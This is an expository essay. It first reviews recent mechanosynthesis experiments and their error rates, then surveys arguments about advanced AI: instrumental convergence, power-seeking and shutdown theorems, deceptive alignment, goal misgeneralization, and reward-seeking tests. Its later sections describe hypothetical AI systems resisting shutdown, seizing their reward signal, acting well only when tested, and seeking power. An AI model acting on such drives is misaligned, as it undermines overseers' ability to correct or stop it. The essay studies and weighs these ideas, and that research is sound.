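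Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, used a larger tool to remove hydrogen from silicon. The tool's body is a rigid cage of nine carbon atoms and one germanium atom, standing on three legs. Two more carbon atoms and an iodine cap sit on top. The operator applies a voltage to remove the iodine, which leaves a highly reactive carbon atom at the top. The operator then lines the tool up with one hydrogen atom on the terrace, moves the two 0.2 nanometres closer together with the voltage at zero, pulls them apart and takes a new image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 0.05 nanometres deeper.

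Calculations indicate that the distance matters because the energy barrier to transferring the hydrogen atom disappears when the surfaces are close enough. The atom has about 2 electronvolts less energy on the carbon than on the silicon, but when the surfaces are further apart, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps it on the silicon. When they are closer, the atom transfers even at 4.4 kelvin. The method removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

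Barrera and colleagues had performed the simple reaction that Moriarty found missing in 2005, though on silicon instead of diamond. They also answered his question about how to change tools without losing the place: the operator moves the terrace over another molecule and finds the same spot in the new image. His question about recharging the tools remains open, because the operator uses each molecule once and then abandons it.

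### Placing carbon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same tool at 4 kelvin to add carbon. They started with a hydrogen-covered terrace and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough between rows of silicon atoms, which left two reactive silicon atoms. They took the iodine off a tool some distance away, lined the tool up with the middle of the pair, set the voltage to zero and approached in small steps as before. The tool's outer carbon atom bonded to one of the silicon atoms. When the surfaces separated, the carbon-germanium bond broke, and the two carbon atoms tipped over and bonded to the other silicon atom as well.

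The microscope does not show the bonds directly, so the researchers have to infer what they have made. The tool produces a different image once the tool has lost its carbon. Imaging with a fresh tool then shows a new feature at the chosen site that matches a simulated image of two carbon atoms bridging the trough. The researchers also cite *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), which describes making the same structure on bare silicon by stripping hydrogen from adsorbed gas molecules. That method is independent, but the paper's authors also worked on the company's other papers.

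The two-carbon units stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin. The team arranged nine of them in an X, 18 carbon atoms in all. It also attached a second unit to one already on the surface through a carbon-carbon bond, making a four-atom chain. Building two such chains side by side takes four transfers.

| Transfer | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a two-carbon unit | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
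| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one unit to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Each count covers only attempts that began with the right structure in place. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four in a row is their product:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

An operator who never corrects a mistake would therefore finish the eight-carbon pattern about 70% of the time. The last two steps had few trials, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%.

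Preparing the site made a large difference. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on bare silicon, with no hydrogen to limit where the carbon could go, the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. It often pulled a silicon atom out of the terrace instead. The researchers then redesigned the tool to remove silicon, replacing the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the end of the tool more tightly, and shortening the legs. The new tool removed silicon without leaving carbon behind in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

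Even with no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could be nearly 2%. Removing silicon also did not always produce the intended surface, because sometimes a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the terrace. The operator then had to remove it with another tool, which Blue and colleagues call a preliminary form of error correction. Their longest sequence removed about ten atoms.

### What the error rate means

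A 70% success rate is fine for a demonstration, but errors add up quickly in longer sequences. If each step works 93.4% of the time, the chance that 100 uncorrected steps all work is 0.934¹⁰⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the operator instead caught every failure and could repair nine out of ten, only 0.66% of steps would leave a lasting error, and a run of 100 would succeed about half the time.

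Drexler's products would need much lower error rates than this. A part containing a million carbon atoms, added two at a time, takes 500,000 transfers. For half of these parts to be perfect, no more than about one transfer in 720,000 can leave a lasting error. The first step in the table fails almost 50,000 times as often. Discarding bad parts or including spares doesn't help much when nearly every part has thousands of mistakes.

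Drexler's 50 *kT* barriers guard against errors caused by heat, but 24 of the 351 transfers in the table failed even at 4 kelvin, where there is very little heat. In nine of them, the tool took a hydrogen atom from beside the target. Cowie and colleagues suggest that the tool may have bent, that the operator's aim may have been slightly off, or that the hydrogen may have crossed the energy barrier by quantum tunnelling. A stiffer tool might bend less, but chemists would still have to measure the error rate of each reaction. Showing with 95% confidence that a reaction fails less than once in 720,000 attempts would take over two million trials without a failure.

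The experiments also showed a limit of simple calculation. The carbon stays on the terrace only if its bond to the tool's germanium atom breaks before its new bond to silicon. Calculations on small model molecules gave the two bonds almost the same strength, 5.200 electronvolts for germanium and 5.139 for silicon. By these figures, the tool should usually pull the carbon back off, but in practice it usually left the carbon behind. A fuller simulation of the tool and terrace, published with the results, reproduced the transfer. But an engineer who had compared only the bond strengths in advance could not have predicted whether this tool would work.

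### Smalley's objections after the experiments

Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection did not hold for the carbon-placing tool, which released its carbon where Cowie and colleagues wanted in 327 of 351 transfers. They worked in a vacuum, which also counts against his claim that such precise chemistry needs a liquid. The operator did not need "fat fingers" to hold the neighbouring atoms, and controlled only the position of the terrace. The forces between the atoms determined how the neighbouring atoms moved, as Drexler had said they would with well-chosen molecules.

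*Mechanosynthesis*, an appraisal published by Biostasis, a site about preserving people at low temperature for later revival, concludes that both problems have proved to be matters of design in these limited systems. That conclusion is fair, although Biostasis has a stake in it because it hopes molecular machines will one day repair frozen patients. Smalley's general claim that mechanical control could not work was wrong for at least these reactions.

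His remark about "a very, very short list" has held up better. The list now includes removing hydrogen or silicon from a silicon surface, adding two carbon atoms to it, and adding two more to those. Biostasis, citing conference abstracts, reports that the company's next stage uses carbon groups that include hydrogen. Drexler's larger claims require the method to extend to most materials, and nobody has shown that it does.

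Jones's worry about surfaces also gained some support. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms formed a new pair on their own in the trough between the rows, even at 4 kelvin. In another case, new pairs appeared while the microscope was taking a picture. The carbon units on hydrogen-covered silicon did not rearrange, so the problem depends on the surface, and a gear designer would have to check each one.

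The silicon-removing tool's record at 77 kelvin is encouraging because a part wobbles about half as much at that temperature as at room temperature. However, the researchers have not reported placing carbon above 4 kelvin.

### From a few atoms to a factory

Nobody has tested the parts of the forecast that concern a factory. Of these, speed is the easiest to quantify. Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula* describes an automated microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules on copper. The microscope needed about 900 moves and more than 25 hours, or roughly 100 seconds per move. Each of Drexler's devices would have to work about 100 million times as fast. The microscope's tip pushed whole molecules without joining them into a larger one, so this was not mechanosynthesis, but it shows what automation of such microscopes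 can do now.

He also needs enormous numbers of devices working in parallel, while CBN's operators make one transfer at a time. Many tool molecules can face the terrace at once, but they land on the surface at random, so they would not line up with a set of chosen sites unless someone arranged them first.

The products are still almost flat. The longest carbon chain has four atoms and bridges a trough in the silicon, and nobody has used these tools to build a block of diamond, let alone a gear. Self-reproduction is even further off, because the microscope is ordinary laboratory equipment and can't make any part of itself. If Drexler did predict in 1995 that complete assemblers would exist by 2026, as a forum contributor recalls, he got the date badly wrong. The experiments came 33 years after *Nanosystems* and tested its lowest level, the individual reaction.

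### Who has checked the results

All the CBN experiments come from one company. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author is or was affiliated with it and that it has filed patents on the work. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who had argued for mechanosynthesis long before the company's experiments, are among the authors and helped conceive the project. Another author, the chemist Damian Allis, said on social media that he had worked on the theory for over 22 years (Future Timeline, 2026). The Canadian government and the company's parent, the Canadian Bank Note Company, both helped fund the research.

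Peer review of the company's two 2025 papers was slow. *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, a company conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, lists both as submitted for review. Thanabalasingam (2026), *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, a talk at a Canadian physics congress in late June 2026, still listed the December paper as submitted. In July, Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) still called the May study "pre-publication". While preparing their own paper, Blue and colleagues had used Microsoft's Copilot to simulate reviewers' comments.

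The researchers identified each product from images and simulations that they made and interpreted themselves. Their commitment to the idea does not make their results wrong, and they report their failures as well as their successes. But Blue and colleagues have not released their data, which the company treats as intellectual property, though it will consider reasonable requests from academics. The most useful check would be for an independent laboratory to synthesise the tool, repeat the first carbon transfer a few hundred times and publish its own count.

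## Arguing about advanced AI before it exists

Drexler could begin with a design and calculate how stiff its parts would be. Nobody has a design for an AI system that outperforms people at everything, so arguments about such a system usually begin with its abilities. The forecaster assumes an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, that chooses extremely well. The forecaster then works out what the agent would do and claims that the answer holds however engineers build it.

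The best-known argument of this kind is about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would use some of the same means to reach them, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. If so, people can predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goal.

### From a chess robot to a general claim

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would have certain drives unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to improve its own software, which would help in every later game, but it must avoid changing its goal by accident. Extra computers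 and energy would help too, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them.

Omohundro used a theorem from economics to answer the objection that real systems might not pursue a goal so single-mindedly. An agent can be exploited unless it acts as though it maximises expected utility, the value of each outcome weighted by its probability. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will go round in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to find and remove such faults whatever its original architecture, which supports the words "of any design". He added the condition that the repair must not require too many resources.

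Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) presented two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a highly intelligent machine might want only to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would likely pursue similar intermediate ones, such as surviving and keeping their final goals unchanged. Bostrom added qualifications that later summaries often omit. Software that can copy itself may not care about any particular copy, and an agent might change its own goal to win a partner's trust. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that the two theses give the outlines of an argument for fearing that the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence, an intellect far beyond any human's, is existential catastrophe.

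### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues gave part of this argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; final version 2021). Suppose an agent can either let somebody switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Suppose also that it cares only about the final outcome. It could rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, and each outcome comes first in six of them. Switching off is therefore best for six rankings, and staying on is best for 18. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best for 99% of rankings.

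The proof works by swapping labels. Exchanging "off" with A in any ranking that puts "off" first produces a ranking that favours staying on. Each of the six "off" rankings produces a different one, so at least as many rankings favour staying on as favour "off". The rankings that put B or C first also favour staying on, which gives it the majority. Turner and colleagues proved similar results for larger environments in which the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of the possibilities after another.

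They also defined the power of a position as the average, over possible goals, of how well an agent could do from there:

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the best total reward the agent could get starting from position *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of being on is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

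The theorem's assumptions are strict. The agent must act optimally, which even superhuman systems rarely do in complicated settings. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the agent must always know the current state. The general result about shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the rewards it receives during any finite period don't affect the outcome. "Most goals" also refers to a count that gives every relabelling of a goal equal weight.

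The assumption of equal weighting matters most for a forecast. Suppose training makes each ranking with "off" first nine times as likely as each of the others. The rankings with "off" first then have a total weight of 54, against 18 for the rest, so the agent accepts shutdown three times out of four, even though the count of rankings has not changed. Turner and colleagues recognised this difficulty, which arises because designers usually try to specify good goals. They also wrote that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking by one agent would disempower others, and they suggested only as a conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Their results can also imply cautious behaviour. A robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase, because breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

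Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that the agent act optimally. The results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) require only that a system be retargetable, meaning that different settings can make it bring about different outcomes. They cover far more systems, but still rely on counting possible settings and don't show which ones training would produce. Turner has since written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the original paper, because it may mislead people into treating optimal policies as a practical guide to trained systems.

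### Replies from two philosophers

J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the argument on its own terms. He granted that a superintelligent agent would have desires, and that without careful design they would amount to a random draw from all possible desires. He proved that in any one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. But he found three biases. With three or more acts to choose from, the agent is more likely to pick one that leaves less to chance. Over sequences of choices, it also leans towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He found no general bias towards gathering resources or improving its own intelligence.

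A preference for more choices is also not the same as a preference for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. If the game stops after ten rounds, the agent has 11 possible plans, ten of which begin with roulette. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would therefore probably start by playing, even though playing all ten rounds would kill it about 84% of the time.

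Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he would rather keep the time it would take to earn it. Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may pursue power and still stop far short of catastrophe. For example, most people want money, but few rob banks to get it. To predict that AI will disempower humanity, a forecaster has to show that many agents would want power enough to accept humanity's disempowerment.

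Thorstad's best objection to the theorem is a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single "off" outcome with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. With 100 such states against A, B and C, about 97% of possible goals would favour entering Dreamland. Engineers could then make a dangerous machine safe by telling it that Dreamland exists. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably say that a sensible agent would treat the 100 states as much the same. But then the number of states on each side is not a good guide to what the agent would do, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown loses its support too. A defender could reply that A, B and C differ in ways an agent is likely to care about, which may well be true, but this is a claim about the agent's goals and doesn't follow from the number of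 states.

Thorstad is less convincing when he turns to existing systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence against the old worry that a machine would follow instructions literally, however absurd the result. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a machine could understand morality perfectly and not act on it, and a chat answer is weak evidence of what a system with real power would do.

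Gallow considers the drive to keep one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it.

These replies show that extreme ability alone is not enough to predict a catastrophe. A forecaster also needs an account of the goals that training would produce, and Gallow concludes that finding out will take careful empirical work. None of the replies shows that advanced AI would be safe.

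### Borrowing Drexler's method

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard connected this style of argument with Drexler's. In *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they proposed studying the mathematical structure of future AI agents as early students of spaceflight had studied rockets. They also cited Alan Turing, who described what computers could and could not do before anyone had built one, and researchers who wrote algorithms for quantum computers that did not yet exist. They admitted to stretching Drexler's definition a little.

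Muehlhauser and Hibbard's main example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable universe that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run the original version, so they restricted their method to finite variants. A rough approximation of AIXI had already played Pac-Man.

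In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that some kinds of AI agents would take control of their own reward signal, much as rats in 1950s experiments pressed a lever to stimulate their brains and neglected to eat. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent dependent on people for its rewards would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. Hibbard found that an agent could avoid taking over its reward signal if, among other conditions, its goal referred to its model of the world instead of the incoming signal. For the second problem, Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value from evidence about people's preferences. The method was useful here even though it involved no forecasting, because researchers could use it to identify faulty designs before anyone built them.

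The rocket comparison is much weaker, though, as support for a forecast. Tsiolkovsky relied on laws of motion that every rocket obeys, but no comparable theory predicts which goals an AI system will acquire from training. Expected-utility theory describes how a consistent agent would choose, but engineers can build machines that are not consistent agents. AI researchers also disagree about how to measure progress. Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?* describes AI as a field that has borrowed its criteria from at least six others, including engineering, philosophy and spectacle. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that some experts did not expect approximations of AIXI to lead to human-level AI.

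Drexler needs only one workable design to show that a molecular factory is possible, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about nearly all AI designs. A proof that one class of agents would seize its reward signal shows that such agents could exist, but not that engineers will build them. Drexler's safety margins are also meant to understate how well his machines would perform. Assuming a perfectly rational agent is not cautious in the same way, because an imperfect agent might seek less power, or might seek it clumsily and do harm that a better planner would have avoided.

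Szabo concluded that consistency with known physical law was not enough to show a technology would work, but he made an exception for computer science. That exception covers the theorem by Turner and colleagues, since anyone can check the proof. It does not cover a prediction that a particular trained system will resist shutdown, because that depends on how training affects the system.

### Objections from present practice

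In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought it was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng was arguing about timing and priorities, and his remark did not address what a superintelligent agent would do if somebody built one. The remark is also dated, because AI was best known in 2015 for recognising images and speech, whereas METR's tests now include tasks that take a skilled person many hours.

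Drexler made a more detailed objection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He started from how engineers actually develop AI, which is roughly what his critics had asked him to do with nanotechnology. He accepted that an agent with an open-ended goal might seek power, but denied that advanced AI had to take that form. Engineers mostly build systems that perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. He argued that a large enough collection of these systems could do everything people want from a superintelligence. Some could help develop better ones, so AI could speed up its own progress without any machine rewriting itself to serve a long-term aim.

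If such a collection could work, highly capable AI need not consist of power-seeking agents. But companies might not choose to build AI that way, because customers also want assistants that can take on long, loosely defined jobs with little supervision, and companies now sell them. A coding assistant that works through a large project and then stops still fits Drexler's description fairly well, but one with a permanent instruction to increase a firm's profits does not.

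Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely even more on experience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still "normal" in their sense. New methods have to become products, people have to adopt those products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Factory owners took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation and caution to keep adoption slow where mistakes are dangerous.

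Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the hypothetical machine that turns the world into paperclips because somebody told it to make paperclips. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less important jobs long before anyone gave it that much authority, and that one that took orders so literally would fail. This is a good argument about a literal-minded machine, but a weaker one about a machine that behaves well in small jobs because it understands that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as a real but speculative risk that developers can study and defend against as they do other engineering problems.

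Critics replied that people had taken up chatbots extraordinarily quickly. In a follow-up that September, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that many people trying a free program is different from organisations changing how they work. They added that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. This reply clarifies their forecast but also makes the forecast harder to refute, because rapid progress in the models and heavy casual use would both be compatible with it. The best test would be whether firms and governments hand consequential decisions to AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

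### The case against waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them, adjusting billions of numbers until a system performs well without knowing what goals it will end up with. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though people went on to invent contraception and artificial sweeteners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire equally unexpected goals because of how training works, not because goals are drawn at random, and they argue that a superintelligence with almost any such goal would have other uses for the matter and energy that people need.

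This at least gives an account of where dangerous goals would come from, which Gallow and Thorstad found missing. Its main weakness is the comparison with evolution. Developers can examine what they produce and change their methods when something goes wrong, which evolution could not do, although they can only reward behaviour they can observe and judge.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Nobody can predict each move a top chess program will make against a beginner, but everyone knows who will win. An ice cube in hot water will melt, whatever path each molecule takes. Forecasters are right to make this distinction, but thermodynamics supports the prediction about the ice and a long record of games supports the one about chess, while predictions about superintelligence have no agreed theory or record to support them.

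Their argument about waiting is harder to answer. Until an AI system is powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, engineers can test it, find mistakes and try again. After that point, a serious mistake is permanent. Every test therefore happens before the conditions that matter most. Engineers face a similar limit with a space probe, which they can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs. If developers ran 1,000 independent trials and saw no attempt to escape control, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 0.3%, but only under the conditions of the trials. A system that could take control, and knew it, would be in different conditions. The authors conclude that governments should agree to halt the race towards superintelligence now.

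If they are right, waiting for the field to mature is dangerous, because the first decisive experiment could also be the disaster. But the argument that a mistake would be irreversible does not establish how likely the disaster is. It applies equally to a danger with a 90% chance and one with a 0.01% chance, which may call for very different policies. The comparison with a space probe also assumes a sharp divide between the time for testing and the time when it is too late. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to give AI more responsibilities gradually, with many chances to notice trouble and take those responsibilities back. Whether those chances would be enough depends on how much the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones, and people on both sides look to experiments on existing models for evidence.

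### Changes of position

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Lifland. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger and more general system, and that such a system would not be normal if people developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor thus accepted a claim about what would follow if such a system arrived soon, but still doubted that it would.

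Some people who take the danger seriously have stopped defending the strongest claim about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the view that training inevitably produces machines that seek power. He thought its supporters had mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof, and he objected especially to the assumption that an AI system pursues one narrow goal. He still considered the risk serious, because training is unpredictable and a system could become dangerous in ways the simple argument does not cover. His position is easier to defend than the claim about "any design", but it predicts less.

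The phrase "the near future" in the joint statement's condition matters more if Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right to bring their forecast forward in November 2026. But METR's study of Anthropic, which prompted that change, measured the speed of AI research, which is not evidence about whether the resulting systems would seek power.

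## Using present AI systems as evidence about later ones

Many AI researchers assume that advanced AI will resemble the systems they can already build, and they look for early versions of its problems in those systems instead of starting from an ideal agent or waiting for advanced AI to arrive. How well this works depends on how much the systems change as they grow.

### The cleaning robot and prosaic AI

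In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out a way for machine-learning researchers to use present systems as evidence about later ones. They complained that talk of superintelligent machines could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and listed five problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They illustrated each with an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to work faster, or disable its own vision so that it saw no mess. It might throw away a phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because its owners could not check every decision. While learning, it might put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that were safe in an office might also be dangerous in a factory.

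Amodei and colleagues found faults in some possible safeguards by imagining awkward cases, much as theorists of superintelligence do. Penalising a robot for any change to a room would protect a vase, but it would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The penalty could instead cover only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing could do harm if the robot was carrying a heavy box. A penalty on influence, measured with information theory, would count a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or not. But Amodei and colleagues chose problems on which a researcher could then train a simple agent and test whether a remedy worked.

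Paul Christiano, one of the co-authors, gave the strategy a name and a bolder justification that November. He called advanced AI "prosaic" if people could build it without any new idea about how intelligence works, essentially by scaling up known methods. He put the chance of this at more than 10%, which he thought was high enough to make prosaic AI the main focus of research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. If AI turned out that way, researchers in 2016 already knew roughly what they would face. Most of what they would learn by waiting, such as the details of network design, would not change the basic problem.

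Christiano also put a limit on the value of waiting. Suppose the right approach depends entirely on some unknown design choice, and the most likely option has a 25% chance of being chosen. Knowing the choice would make the work at most four times as productive (1/0.25), because researchers could assume that option now and be right a quarter of the time. The limit holds only if people have already thought of the option that is eventually chosen.

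Theorists at MIRI were open to this strategy. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* introduced a new project on the grounds that future general AI might plausibly share many qualities with existing machine learning. The project's agenda, by Taylor (2016), required that solutions also work on much more capable systems, so they must not depend on the machine failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

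The two sides disagreed more about the odds of aligning prosaic AI, which Christiano expected to be easier than MIRI did. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, one of his reasons was that many problems about algorithms are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. This offers little reassurance if the AI arrives in ten years, because a problem solvable within 100 years may still be unsolved by then.

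### Steinhardt's case for using both kinds of evidence

Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author of the 2016 paper, examined the strategy's main assumption in his 2022 essay series *More Is Different for AI*. He took the title from the physicist Philip Anderson, who had argued that large quantities of something can behave quite differently from small ones. For example, uranium starts a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed closely together.

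Steinhardt thought AI often broke from earlier trends. In one family of language models, the score for translating after seeing a few examples rose from about 5 to 25 on a standard scale as the models grew from 100 million to 400 million parameters. In another experiment, small networks got every training example right after 1,000 steps, but they got almost every new example wrong until about 100,000 steps. Steinhardt had generally preferred to forecast by extending trends, and these cases troubled him. He argued that if trends in AI keep breaking, extending that pattern means expecting more breaks.

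Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that many sudden jumps in AI ability come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to get all ten digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right 80% of the time, it will get the whole sum right about 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, the figure is about 60%. Steady improvement on the digits therefore looks like a sudden jump on the sums. The model still becomes useful suddenly for somebody who needs correct sums, but a forecaster tracking accuracy per digit could have predicted it.

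Steinhardt concluded that forecasters should combine several kinds of evidence. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, he gave existing machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, and thought experiments 2. He also thought it defensible to weight thought experiments twice as heavily as machine learning, but not to weight either one five times as heavily as the other, which he believed many people were doing implicitly.

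The choice of weights can make a large difference. If existing systems suggest a 5% chance of some danger and a thought experiment suggests 50%, weighting existing systems two to one gives 20%, and the reverse gives 35%. With five-to-one weights, the results are 12.5% and 42.5%. A reader replied that it is hard to assign such weights without a specific question, since future AI will probably resemble each source of evidence in some respects and not in others. The reader was right, and the record on particular predictions is more informative than any general ratio.

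### Learned goals, from theory to experiment

One prediction began as theory. Training searches for a system that scores well, and it may find one that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the system's goal might differ from the one the programmers had specified. In the worst case, which they called deceptive alignment, a capable system would act as though it shared the programmers' goal when it did not. They said that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous cases, and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

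Steinhardt worked through the same possibility in *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*. He wrote that he usually starts out doubting such thought experiments, but doubts them somewhat less when he remembers how often scale has brought surprises. His remaining doubt comes from the poor fit between the thought experiment and how neural networks work.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experimental examples of the milder part of the prediction. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, to teach an agent a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere,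 the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin or simply going right, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It kept going right in all 114 cases. In another game, which Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, the agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each. After training with few keys, it treated collecting keys as an end in itself and went out of its way to collect every key in levels where half of them were useless.

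The coin result is less dramatic in numbers than in the videos, because an agent running right will often hit the coin by accident. A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of new levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The problem was also easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often.

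In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stressed that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly. The designers did want the agent to get the coin, but nothing in the training levels favoured "get the coin" over "go right". *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, the agent may end up with either. Langosco and colleagues warned that they had not shown that their agents searched internally for ways to reach a goal, so the experiment did not test Hubinger's whole theory. It did not test deception either.

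Experiments on present systems can test whether the wrong goal a machine will learn is predictable, which matters to theorists who treat that goal as a random draw. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They offered each agent pairs of objects, including shapes and colours it had never seen. A single score for each object predicted which of the two the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history alone.

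In one experiment, agents relied more on shape than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. So learned goals may be predictable within one kind of experiment but hard to predict in another.

The most important recent result concerns a much larger system. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a language model learns to do what its developers want or what it thinks will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. The two goals produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Telling the model what the grader rewards is not a reliable way to distinguish them, because the model may recognise the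 test. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other's implied the reverse.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. The models were snapshots from the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

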